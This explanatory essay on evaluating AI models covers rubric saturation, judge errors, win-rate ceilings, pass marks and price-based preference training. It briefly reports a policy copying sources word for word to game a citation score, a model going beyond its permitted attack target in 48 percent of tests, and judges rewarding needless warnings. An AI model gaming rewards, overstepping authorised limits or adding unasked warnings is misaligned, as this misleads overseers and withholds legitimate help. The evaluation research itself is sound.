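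The new criteria can become too easy as well. In 80 percent of replacements, at least one of the eight scripts lost points on the new criteria. But when 846 of these criteria came up again in the second pass through the data, all eight scripts got full marks on 24.5 percent of them. A person or a model therefore has to keep revising the rubric for as long as the policy improves.

### Keeping the criteria that separate answers most

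In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) revised rubrics at every step while training a model with 8 billion parameters to search for sources and write long research reports with citations. Before training, a rubric-writing model searched the web and wrote starting criteria for each question, which were kept throughout. During training, it read the latest reports from the model being trained, along with the sources that model had found, and added criteria for strengths and faults the rubric didn't cover. One such fault was copying source text word for word to improve the citation score.

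After each round of scoring, Shao, Asai and colleagues remove any added criterion on which every report got the same score. They rank the rest by how much the scores vary and keep the highest-ranked ones. Without the added criteria, the average on three tests was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. The finished model averaged 65.6 on four tests, up from 53.9 before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Deep Research, a commercial product, averaged 64.9.

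The same approach did worse on video scripts, where Tian, Xu and colleagues' model scored 70.4 with an adapted version of it and 72.0 with fixed rubrics. This is weak evidence against the approach, because they were testing a rival method on a task it wasn't made for. But the difference between the tasks may matter. For a research report, new criteria can include facts from sources the policy has just found. Writing a script involves no comparable research, so a criterion may stay on the list only because it separates the answers, even if that separation reflects taste or judging error.

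Spreading scores out is therefore a poor goal by itself. A criterion such as "mentions a mirror" would separate the two answers about the sky but favor the wrong one. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a rubric writer alongside the policy and rewards the writer for spreading the scores out. It also rewards the writer for covering different qualities, agreeing with a rubric written in advance, and giving feedback that helps the policy improve its answers. The last two rewards make it harder for the writer to earn reward by drawing arbitrary distinctions.

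### Deciding when the rubric is at fault

RACE revises rubrics only when the scores suggest a need. When a group's scores are almost the same, it skips the group and checks whether the answers also resemble each other in wording and meaning. If they do, the policy has stopped producing variety. If they differ, the rubric has probably missed something, so RACE saves the group's highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

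Once about 40 percent of recent groups of answers have high and nearly equal scores, the model stops answering prompts and practices writing rubrics. It earns a reward when its rubric widens the score gap between two saved answers without changing which one scores higher. When its rubrics stop improving, it goes back to answering prompts. The method starts with the 40 percent threshold and adjusts it during training.

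Chen, Jiang and colleagues report an average of 73.0 on eight tests with RACE, against 71.3 for the fixed schedule with the same number of policy updates. When they put the skipped groups back into the policy's training, the average fell to 70.8. Exact ties contribute nothing to training even when they are included, so the benefit probably came from leaving out near-ties, where the formula turns tiny differences into large advantages. About a quarter of the groups still had identical scores under RACE, so it limited the ceiling effect but did not remove it.

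The old rubric gave the two answers in each saved pair nearly equal scores, yet its ranking determines which one the new rubric is trained to score higher. If that ranking was wrong, training exaggerates the mistake. The gains on tests with known correct answers suggest that the ranking was right often enough to be useful.

The same experiment shows that a reward can separate almost every pair of answers without separating them by the right quality. A reward model trained on comparisons gives scores with many decimal places, so two answers almost never tie. Skywork, the reward model that had competed with checklists in earlier research, was by far the best at picking the preferred answer on RewardBench 2, with 86.4 percent against 49.2 percent for RACE's rubrics. Yet it produced the weakest policy of all the methods, with an average of 63.5. Most of the eight tests measure reasoning or knowledge,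 which may be why predicting people's preferences well helped so little.

### Full marks for missing content

All these methods assume that an answer with full marks has met the criterion, which isn't always true when a cheap model does the judging. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, give the example of a patient who asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent and whether this varies by region. The rubric gives points for asking where the patient lives. The answer only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it the points anyway.

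To see how common this is, they took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion. A model deleted everything in each answer that satisfied the criterion and left the general statements. The judges then scored the shortened answers:

| Judge | Credit kept after losing the required content | Credit kept after losing only general statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
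| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

If the judges had graded accurately, the middle column would be near zero. Both judges are cheap models of the kind developers use for training, and a stronger judge would probably do better. But with judges like these, a criterion can look saturated even when many answers don't meet it. Replacing it with a harder one would then end training on something the policy hasn't learned.

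Fan and Yoon have the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. They use only the lowest score. Together with several other changes, including rewording vague criteria, this raised accuracy on a set of medical research questions by 6 to 20 points over ordinary training. A developer can also use the deletion test alone, before deciding that a criterion has become too easy.

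### A stricter sum of the same criteria

Testers can raise a ceiling without writing new criteria by changing how they combine results on the existing ones. For example, GDP.pdf, a test with questions about long professional documents, counts an attempt as a success only if it meets every criterion for its task. The test has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a guide from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 31 percent of attempts and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on 27 percent.

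A rough calculation shows how this rule lowers scores and widens the gap between models. The tasks have about 13 criteria each. If a model met each criterion independently 91.2 percent of the time, it would meet all of them on about 31 percent of attempts. At 90.2 percent, it would do so on about 27 percent. Scored by the share of criteria met, these two models might be near the top and one point apart. Requiring them to meet every criterion leaves both far from the top and widens the gap to four points. Real criteria aren't independent, so the true shares may differ.

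This rule gives a near miss no credit and increases the effect of judging errors. If a judge wrongly fails 1 percent of the criteria that an answer meets, about 12 percent of perfect answers will fail a task with 13 criteria. Even a flawless system would then average only about 88 percent.

### The ceiling on a win rate

Comparisons are supposed to avoid ceiling effects, since a judge can always prefer a better answer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) lists "no upper limit" among the strengths of OpenAI's test of professional work. The full test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and the tasks take an experienced professional an average of seven hours each. For a public set of 220 tasks, other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The main score is how often the model wins or ties.

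A score of this kind can't go above 100 percent, and it flattens out well before that. Elo ratings, which come from chess, show how. They use the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, so that a lead of d points gives odds of 10 to the power d/400 to 1:

| Lead in Elo points | Expected win rate | Expected losses in 220 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 110 |
| 200 | 76% | 53 |
| 400 | 91% | 20 |
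| 600 | 97% | 7 |
| 800 | 99% | 2 |

The first 400 points of a lead add 41 percentage points to the win rate, and the next 400 add only 8. A system 600 points ahead of the human experts and one 800 points ahead would differ by about five tasks out of 220, which could easily be luck. Counting ties as successes also pushes scores toward the ceiling, since a model that only matched the experts would score 100 percent if the judges called every comparison a tie.

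In the original study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of the time. By December 2025, the top score in *GDPVAL*, a review by the engineer Aman Arora (2025), was 70.9 percent, for GPT-5.2. That rise closed more than two fifths of the gap to 100 percent. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a much later model, reports dozens of test results but no GDPval score.

Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated this difficulty and suggested replacing the human work with work from increasingly strong models. The test therefore has no upper limit only if someone keeps updating the work used for comparison. That still revises the standard, though it is much easier than rewriting thousands of criteria.

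### New opponents and the same judges

Artificial Analysis has done roughly what Patwardhan and colleagues proposed. In its version, GDPval-AA, models do the 220 public tasks and compete with one another, and other models judge the results. The anchor is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with a fixed rating of 1600. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* showed these leaders in late November 2026:

| Model | Rating | Margin of error |
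|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | ±27 |

Claude Opus 5.5 is expected to beat the fixed DeepSeek model about 82 percent of the time, so the scale still has plenty of room for higher scores. But the leading models are now hard to tell apart. A real lead of 9 points would mean winning 51.3 percent of comparisons, and confirming it would take nearly 6,000 direct comparisons.

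More comparisons help only if the judges can see the difference between the answers. GDPval's human experts spent more than an hour on each comparison and agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. If two experts judge independently, each has a probability p of choosing the better work and there are no ties, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 71 percent agreement corresponds to a p of about 82 percent. If the competing work improved until each expert was right only 60 percent of the time, they would agree 52 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

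Falling agreement is therefore a sign that comparisons are also reaching a limit, either because the answers are equally good or because the judges are missing a difference. Testers can find out which by adding a serious error to one of two equally good answers and checking whether the judges choose the other.

Automated judges may have particular trouble judging systems stronger than themselves. Artificial Analysis uses Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash to compare office work in another of its tests, AA-Briefcase, and developers have since released stronger models. An older judge can still be useful, because spotting an error can be easier than avoiding it, but it may miss the subtle errors that distinguish one strong system from another.

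Judges who can't see deeper differences may also decide by appearance. On the previous version of GDPval-AA, GPT-6 Astra was rated about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies that judges would prefer Sol's work about 56 percent of the time. AA-Briefcase instead uses a rubric to check whether the task succeeded, and has judges compare analysis and presentation separately. Artificial Analysis found that Astra's rubric scores and analysis rating went up on that benchmark, while its presentation rating went down.

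We would expect this pattern if presentation counted for a lot in overall comparisons. But Astra also took about half as many steps per task on GDPval-AA as its predecessor, so its work there may have been less thorough. We could tell these explanations apart with separate verdicts on content and appearance, but not with a single overall verdict.

An open-ended scale can also end up with a ceiling when a tester combines it with other results. For its overall index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from a model's AA-Briefcase rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Increases in the rating beyond 2,500 therefore don't raise the model's index score. The company says it may change these numbers as models improve.

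### When every answer should pass

Reaching the ceiling is sometimes the goal, as in Glaser's programmed instruction and many safety requirements. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra includes one perfect score that means a harder test is needed and another that is the desired result.

On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100 percent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5 percent. OpenAI was concerned that these older flaws might have been in the models' training data, so it built a version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0 percent on that version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 percent. The original test hid how far Astra was from mastery and understated its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, so the harder test is needed to assess how dangerous a model could be.

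OpenAI also tested whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and Astra in none. No model can improve on zero, and ranking two models that both stayed within bounds would serve no purpose. How they would behave in other situations remains uncertain. By a standard statistical rule, a model with no failures in 100 independent cases could still have a failure rate of about 3 percent. It therefore makes more sense to test more cases and harder ones than to grade the passes more finely.

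Grading safe answers more finely can do harm in training. Suppose all eight answers to a question about medicines are safe. A judge who must say which of two is safer will usually pick one, as the judges in Tripathi and colleagues' test did. The judge may pick the answer with the longest warning, and over many prompts the policy will learn to add unnecessary warnings. A pass-or-fail safety criterion gives all eight answers the same score, so it has no effect on the GRPO update, which then depends on the helpfulness criteria.

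The rubric should still include the safety criterion. It has no effect while every answer passes, but it will lower the score of the first answer that fails. RARE's replacement rule could remove such a criterion because all eight answers get full marks on it. Developers who revise rubrics automatically can prevent this by making safety requirements permanent, as Shao, Asai and colleagues do with the criteria they write before training.

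## What a score says about quality

A hospital that learns that chatbot A beat chatbot B in 73 percent of comparisons knows which one to prefer, but not whether either is safe to use. If it learns that A met 70 percent of the criteria on a medical rubric, it still has to find out whether 70 percent is enough. People may want to know which answer is better, whether it is good enough, how much better it is, and why. Each kind of label supplies only some of this:

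| Label | Which is better? | Good enough? | How much better? | Why? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Yes | No | Only if win rates measure size | No |
| Comparison with a price attached | Yes | No | Yes, if prices measure value | No |
| Pass-or-fail label | Only if one passes and one fails | Yes, by that judge's standard | No | No |
| Rubric score | Yes, unless the scores tie | Only with a justified pass mark | In points, which depend on the weights | Yes, for the listed criteria |

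### The missing zero

A reward model trained on comparisons might give two explanations of why the sky is blue rewards of 2 and 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters should prefer the first 73 percent of the time, because e²/(e² + e¹) is 0.73. The model might also score two answers about cleaning a bathroom that both recommend mixing bleach with another cleaner, which can produce poisonous gas. If it gives −8 to the answer that also says to open a window and −9 to the other, raters should again prefer the higher-scoring answer 73 percent of the time, because the rewards still differ by 1.

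The minus signs look like a warning, but the zero on a Bradley-Terry scale is arbitrary, and adding 10 turns these rewards into 2 and 1. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that the added constant can even be different for every prompt. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and c(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt, then:

[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

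Comparisons within prompts can't show that the sky answer, which scored 2, is better than the bathroom answer, which scored −8. The InstructGPT researchers shifted all scores by a constant so that their contractors' answers averaged zero, but this doesn't solve the problem, because one constant can't correct thousands of prompts separately.

Training often doesn't need a reward scale with a meaningful zero. In the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies all these factors by the same amount, so the rescaling cancels the change. The lack of a meaningful zero matters when someone has to decide whether to show an answer at all or release a system.

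The level of quality can also matter when a developer chooses which pairs to train on. *AIR* (2025) compared pairs with similar gaps in score but different levels of quality, such as 9 against 7 and 3 against 1. Training on pairs whose winner scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points higher overall than training on pairs whose winner scored 6 or less. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found only a slight effect of quality, but the two answers in each of its pairs had identical scores, so a model could learn little from them at any level. *AIR* is the better test of whether the level of quality, which a comparison leaves out, matters, because the answers within each of its pairs differed in score.

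### Adding a floor to a comparison

Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, lets voters reject both. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes a voter who has a minimum acceptable quality in mind and chooses "both are bad" if even the better answer falls below it. A voter who knew about the gas would choose this option for the bathroom answers.

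The minimum changes over time, however. Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed. On average, 17.1 percent of the votes rejected both answers, and for the same pair of models this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The rise was similar when they compared voters only with their own earlier votes, and adjusting for the difficulty and subject of the prompts made little difference. During 2024, voters who did pick a winner picked the stronger model about as often at the end as at the start. Voters may have demanded more or noticed more faults, but we can't tell which from the votes.

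The way an analyst counts the votes can also discard information about whether answers are acceptable. In the ratings that Chen, Zheng and Zhu calculated, a "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each model, the same as a tie between two excellent answers. When a voter picks a winner, the vote doesn't show whether the losing answer was acceptable. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest asking voters for a forced choice and, separately, whether the answers are acceptable.

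Another way to set a minimum standard is to compare each answer with a reference answer. Suppose an acceptable answer about the bathroom has a reward of −5. Subtracting that from the rewards of the two dangerous answers leaves −3 and −4, and cancels any constant the model added for that prompt. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the dangerous answers would beat the reference only 5 and 2 percent of the time. Someone still has to establish that the reference is acceptable. A refusal could serve as the reference for dangerous requests, but would be useless for the question about the sky, where almost any attempt would beat it.

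Pass-or-fail labels directly set a minimum standard, as the safety labels in Safe RLHF do. Zhao describes KTO, a training method that can work from such labels alone, with people marking answers desirable or undesirable without comparing them. Each label still depends on the person's standard for passing, and the Arena votes suggest that this standard may differ between people who label answers a year apart.

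### What 70 percent means

A rubric score does have a zero, since an answer can meet none of the criteria. But the percentage above that zero depends on choices that have nothing to do with the answer. The scores of the two answers about the sky, where A's only fault was the word "molecules" and B's was the wrong cause, change considerably with the rubric:

| How the judge scores the answers | A | B |
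|---|---|---|
| Cause 5 points, vocabulary 3, length 2 | 70% | 50% |
| Equal weights | 67% | 67% |
| Cause split into two items worth 5 points each | 80% | 33% |
| Original weights, but the judge accepts "molecules" | 100% | 50% |

The third row splits the cause into "air scatters light" and "it scatters blue more than red". A gains ten points because the rubric's author wrote one requirement as two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) acknowledges that combining whole tests has a similar problem, because splitting one test into two similar ones in effect doubles its weight.

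A tester also has to choose how to summarize the rulings over many prompts. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports the average share of criteria met on 615 questions. It also reports the share of answers that met every criterion, as GDP.pdf does. These two summaries can rank systems differently. Suppose each question has ten criteria. A system that misses one criterion on every question scores 90 percent by the first summary and 0 by the second. A system that meets every criterion on 80 percent of the questions and none on the rest scores 80 percent by both. A company that wants a first draft may prefer the first system, while one that can't check every answer may prefer the second if its failures are obvious.

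A score also depends on the judge's severity, so the same score from two judges can reflect different quality. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), AI models marked physics essays out of 100. Without a mark scheme, Grok's marks differed from human marks by 9.6 points on average and Gemini's by 25.1, while two human markers typically differed by 6.8. Giving the models the mark scheme left the error of their combined marks at about 13 points.

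Absolute scores can also fail to show which answer is better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that a judge scoring answers separately gave both answers the same score in 67 percent of pairs. In 3,662 of the tied pairs, the study's reference measure favored one answer. When the judge compared the two answers directly, it nearly always chose one, with 78.5 percent accuracy. The tied answers in Tripathi and colleagues' formatting test were equally compliant, but many of the tied answers here differed in ways that the same kind of judge could detect by comparing them directly.

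Two versions of a system can be compared if the same judge scores both with the same rubric, but a score alone isn't evidence that an answer is good enough.

### How examiners set a pass mark

Examiners have faced this problem for decades. In *Setting Performance Standards*, Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004) cite the measurement specialist Michael Kane's distinction between a performance standard, which is the minimally adequate level of performance for some purpose, and a passing score, which is the point on a test's scale that represents that level. A panel of judges translates the standard into a passing score. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, say that no "true" passing score exists for a panel to discover.

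The best-known method carries the name of William Angoff, who had doubted that criteria are ever free of norms, though he credited the idea to his colleague Ledyard Tucker. The judges first agree on what a borderline candidate knows, meaning someone who only just deserves to pass. For each question, every judge then estimates the probability that such a candidate would answer correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score that judge expects from a borderline candidate. Suppose three judges consider a first-aid test with five questions:

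| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling a burn | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Stopping a nosebleed | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Treating a sprain | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Recognizing a stroke | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Treating heatstroke | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Expected score | 3.20 | 3.40 | 2.80 |

The average is 3.13 out of 5. Nobody can score 3.13, so the authorities must decide whether 3 is enough or a candidate needs 4. Zieky and Perie recommend that judges discuss their estimates and revise them if they wish, and they cite research in favor of panels of 10 to 15 judges. They also recommend showing judges how real candidates did, since the judges will rely on some idea of that anyway.

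The same method works for rubrics, with expected points in place of probabilities. If a judge thinks barely acceptable answers about the sky would average 4.5 of the 5 points for the cause, 1.8 of the 3 for vocabulary and 1.6 of the 2 for length, the pass mark is the total, 7.9, so Answer A fails with 7 points.

The bookmark method requires fewer numbers from judges. The organizers use real candidates' results to arrange the questions from easiest to hardest, and each judge places a bookmark before the first question that a borderline candidate probably couldn't answer. By convention, "could answer" means having at least a 67 percent chance of answering correctly. A statistical model then turns the bookmark's position into a score.

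In the simplest such model, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the chance of a correct answer, with the question as the candidate's opponent. Suppose the five questions have difficulties of −1.5, −0.5, 0.3, 1.0 and 1.8, and a judge places the bookmark after the third. A candidate with an ability of 1.0, about 0.7 above that question's difficulty, has a 67 percent chance of answering it correctly. That candidate's chances on the five questions are 92, 82, 67, 50 and 31 percent, so the expected score, which becomes the pass mark, is 3.2. If the organizers had defined "could answer" as a 50 percent chance, the same bookmark would have given a pass mark of 2.6, so this convention affects the result as much as many judges' opinions do.

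### Justifying a release threshold

In both methods, judges have to imagine a borderline candidate. Teachers have met many, but few people have comparable experience of borderline AI systems, whose strengths can be distributed very differently from a person's. Using the pass mark from a human exam doesn't solve this problem. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025) compares models' scores with the pass marks of professional exams on privacy and AI governance, which correspond to answering roughly 66 to 83 percent of questions correctly. Examiners can assume that a person who passes also has ordinary abilities that no question tests, but a model with the same score may lack them.

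A developer would do better to start from actual work. Zieky and Perie recommend the contrasting groups method when judges can see what candidates produced. Experts who don't know the scores sort the work into adequate and inadequate, and the organizers work out what share is adequate at each score. Suppose experts did this with a few hundred medical answers:

| Rubric score | Share that experts find adequate |
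|---|---|
| 50–59% | 35% |
| 60–69% | 52% |
| 70–79% | 76% |
| 80–89% | 91% |
| 90–100% | 98% |

The pass mark then depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If passing a bad answer is k times as harmful as rejecting a good one, answers should pass only where the adequate share is at least k/(k + 1). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, that share is 50 percent and the pass mark is 60. If passing a bad answer is three times as harmful, the share is 75 percent and the pass mark is 70. At nine times, the share is 90 percent and the pass mark is 80. A score of 70 can therefore be good enough for one use and too low for another, even when everyone agrees about the answers.

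This gives a pass mark for individual answers, but a developer has to decide whether to release a whole system. Zieky and Perie suggest having at least 100 candidates in each category, and no developer has 100 adequate and 100 inadequate versions of a system, so the developer must also decide what share of answers must pass. A close case remains uncertain even with 400 independently sampled answers. If 95 percent of them pass, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so a system that scores just above a 95 percent threshold could easily have a true pass rate below it.

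To justify the threshold as an exam board would, the developer would have to publish much more than the number. The professional standards that Cizek and colleagues quote call for the judges' qualifications, their instructions, how closely they agreed, the error around the pass mark, and how often a second test would give the same verdict. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) proposes that the judges' scores reach a reliability of at least 0.80 before anyone uses them to decide on deployment. After release, the developer would also have to check whether users' experience supports the threshold.

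One of the professional standards is that the pass mark for a credential should depend on what the job requires, not on how many people the organizers want to pass. An AI developer who lowers a threshold because a finished model has just missed it would break this rule.

### When order alone can't choose a model

When two systems both pass, choosing between them may require knowing how much better the winning answer is on each prompt. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B has slightly better style on the other two, improvements worth 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is far better overall, since its improvements total 100 and B's total 0.4.

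They prove that no training method can reliably get such choices right using only labels of the form "for this prompt, this answer is better", however many it has. Every such method picks the wrong model for some set of available models and some consistent preference among them.

The proof needs only two prompts. Suppose A has the better answer to the first and B to the second. Two developers agree about that but attach different values to it:

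| | A's advantage on prompt 1 | B's advantage on prompt 2 | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 100 | 0.2 | A |
| Second developer | 0.2 | 100 | B |

Both developers record identical labels, so any method will choose the same model for both, and that model will be wrong for one of them. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help.

The theorem matters only if training has to give up quality on some prompts to gain it on others. Whitfill and Slocum looked for signs of this by tracking 100 test comparisons through a DPO run. The overall fit improved, but it ended up worse than at the start on 27 percent of the prompts.

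### Putting a price on an improvement

Their remedy is to ask people for the most they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five labelers gave more than 25,000 such judgments on answers from Chatbot Arena and a dataset from Anthropic. Some labels used a different unit, with a chosen reference improvement counted as 1. The labelers reported that judging the size of the improvement as well took only 6 to 10 percent longer than just picking the better answer.

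In one example, a user asked for common data structures. One answer listed several, and the other was just the error message "#NAME?". The labeler's value for the difference between them was 6.34. For two accurate answers about the term "nuclear family", it was 0.13.

These labels are still comparisons, because a labeler always sees two answers and puts a price on the difference between them. Whitfill and Slocum prove that the underlying values are determined only up to a change of scale and a separate constant for each prompt, the same c(x) as before. A labeler might pay a dollar to replace one bathroom answer with the other, but the label wouldn't show that both could poison someone.

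To train on the prices, they changed DPO's objective. For a pair of answers, let g be β times the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the better answer over the worse one, where β is a setting that controls how far the model may move. If w is the price, the two methods minimize:

DPO: −log(1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ))

With prices: (g − w)²

DPO keeps pushing g higher for every pair, though with less force as g grows. The version with prices pushes g only toward a target, which is large when the improvement is valuable and small when it isn't.

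### What the prices added

In the first of Whitfill and Slocum's three experiments, labelers priced the differences between two models that gave different answers to only three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. Training with prices favored the preferred model in 90.3 percent of 401 cases. Ordinary DPO, which uses only the order of the answers, favored it in 83.3 percent, so order alone was usually enough. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, and training with prices favored the preferred model in 92 percent of those. This is the most direct of the three tests because it checks the prices against a choice between whole models.

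The second experiment trained a model with 7 billion parameters on simulated preferences. A reward model supplied the exact size of each gap, and training on these sizes produced an average reward about 50 percent higher than DPO did. This method did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. But this is close to a best case, because the labels contained no human error and measured the same quantity used to grade the result.

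The third used the real prices to train the same kind of model:

| Test | DPO | With prices |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as Claude rated it | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

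The pattern fits the theory, since the model trained with prices did better where more was at stake and worse on style. But the evidence is weak. Both models favored the preferred answer about half the time, as expected by chance. The two style figures exactly match 6 and 5 correct out of 9, so the style sample may have been very small. The results also changed with β. At one other value, the share of preferred answers rose to 65 percent with prices and stayed at 50 percent with DPO. At another, it fell to 34 percent for both. The methods scored about the same on knowledge tests such as MMLU.

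### Whether payments measure value

Whitfill and Slocum assume that a model's value is the sum of the values of its answers, each weighted by how likely the model is to give it. With the numbers in their example, 501 small improvements in style would outweigh the medical correction. A developer who wouldn't give up the correction for any number of style improvements can't express that preference by assigning the correction a finite value, and needs a separate minimum requirement for safety.

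They also assume that a dollar is worth the same to a labeler whatever the amount. To put the five labelers on a common scale, they divide each labeler's prices by how widely those prices vary. This corrects for someone who tends to name bigger numbers, but it would also shrink the prices of someone who was right to name bigger numbers because they happened to see more dangerous answers.

The labelers named prices, but no money changed hands. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which what people said they would pay was fairly close to what they actually paid, but much of that research concerns goods that people buy for themselves. A labeler who prices a correction to medical advice isn't the patient and may not recognize the danger. On a small shared set of examples, the labelers agreed only about 67 percent of the time.

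*PRISM-X* (2026) asked people to bid for a weekly subscription to each of several models. In the auction, a random price decided what a successful bidder would pay, so nobody could gain by bidding above or below the subscription's true value to them. The average bid was $2.96, and 18.2 percent of bids were zero, although the researchers explained afterward that they couldn't provide the subscriptions. People bid for a model rather than an improvement, so a zero means that the model isn't worth paying for. But bids couldn't go below zero, so a useless model and a harmful one could both get $0.

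### Whether noise reveals size

Supporters of comparisons reply that the theorem assumes labels never vary, whereas real judges are inconsistent. Thurstone built his scale from that inconsistency. If judges choose one answer 99 percent of the time and another only 55 percent, perhaps the first is a bigger improvement.

Whitfill and Slocum reply that nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. The Bradley-Terry model gives the two improvements similar sizes because both are easy to see. Preference datasets also usually contain only one judgment of each pair, too few to estimate a win rate. A reward model can partly make up for this by learning from similar pairs, but it still learns how predictable a choice is, not how much the choice matters.

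They also object that the prices don't follow the bell-like curve in the Bradley-Terry model. This objection is weaker, because the curve describes repeated judgments of a single pair, not the range of values across many pairs.

Votes on Chatbot Arena are independent evidence that win rates reflect more than the size of the quality gap between two models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that the larger version of Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7 percent of their direct contests, excluding ties. The two models' results against the same other models implied a win rate of only 60.3 percent. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the gap between them appears about 45 percent larger in the direct votes than in those other results.

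Across 1.8 million votes, Bakshi and colleagues found that the log-odds of one version of a model beating another were 1.37 times as large as their scores implied. A likely reason is that closely related models write similar answers, so voters can concentrate on the few details that differ. A high win rate can therefore mean that two answers are easy to compare. Bakshi and colleagues studied scores for whole models, and they only hypothesize that the same effect occurs in reward models.

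### Whether rubric weights do the same job

Rubric weights settle trade-offs within one prompt, since an item worth 5 points counts for more than one worth 2. The usual scoring then divides each answer's points by the points available for that prompt, which removes most of the information about how much items count relative to those in other prompts.

Suppose the burn rubric gives 4 of its 12 points for not recommending butter, and the rubric for a poem about a cat gives 4 of its 12 points for rhyme. A policy that learns to rhyme but starts recommending butter keeps the same average score. The developer can fix this by giving the burn prompt ten times the weight, but someone has to choose that number. The two rubrics can be written without comparing a burn with a poem, whereas a labeler who prices both improvements has to compare them. The training method also has to preserve the relative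 sizes of the improvements. GRPO divides by the spread of each group's scores, so it would discard much of the information in either weights or prices.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's stated priorities with the answers they rated highly. The average match was near zero when the researchers measured qualities using text features they had designed, but positive when they used other participants' impressions of the same qualities. Someone may therefore sincerely value clarity, but giving it weight may still do little good if the rubric item measures it badly.

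A developer could test rubric weights the way Whitfill and Slocum tested prices in their first experiment. The developer would ask experts to choose between two models that differ on only a few prompts, then check whether the weighted scores favor the same model. The weights are wrong if, for example, the experts choose the model that answered the burn question correctly but the scores favor the one that rhymes.

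## Comparing systems over time

Suppose a system met 70 percent of a rubric's criteria last year and its successor meets 75 percent this year. The rise is hard to interpret if the developer also changed the judge model and replaced the easiest criteria. Ratings from comparisons have the further problem that a system's opponents change too.

A developer who has kept last year's model can give it the same tasks as this year's model and have the same judges assess both sets of answers. Examiners don't have this advantage, because last year's students can't sit this year's exam. Outside testers can't always do it either, because companies withdraw old models. They then have to link the two years' results through whatever the two rounds of testing have in common.

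### How the pool changes a rating

Suppose a ranking always sets the average rating of its systems at 1500. Last year it covered systems A, B and C. This year A and B have dropped out, and two stronger systems, D and E, have joined:

| System | Last year | This year | This year, on last year's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1400 | – | – |
| B | 1500 | – | – |
| C | 1600 | 1333 | 1600 |
| D | – | 1533 | 1800 |
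| E | – | 1633 | 1900 |

C's rating has fallen by 267 points even though nobody has changed C. E is now 300 points ahead of C and should beat it 85 percent of the time, but E's rating of 1633 looks barely better than C's 1600 from last year.

Because C is in both pools, testers can use it to link the two sets of ratings. Adding 267 points to each of this year's ratings puts C back at 1600 and E at 1900. If several systems are in both pools, testers can calculate the adjustment for each and use the average. When those adjustments differ widely, the link is doubtful, because the judges or tasks may have changed in a way that favors some systems over others.

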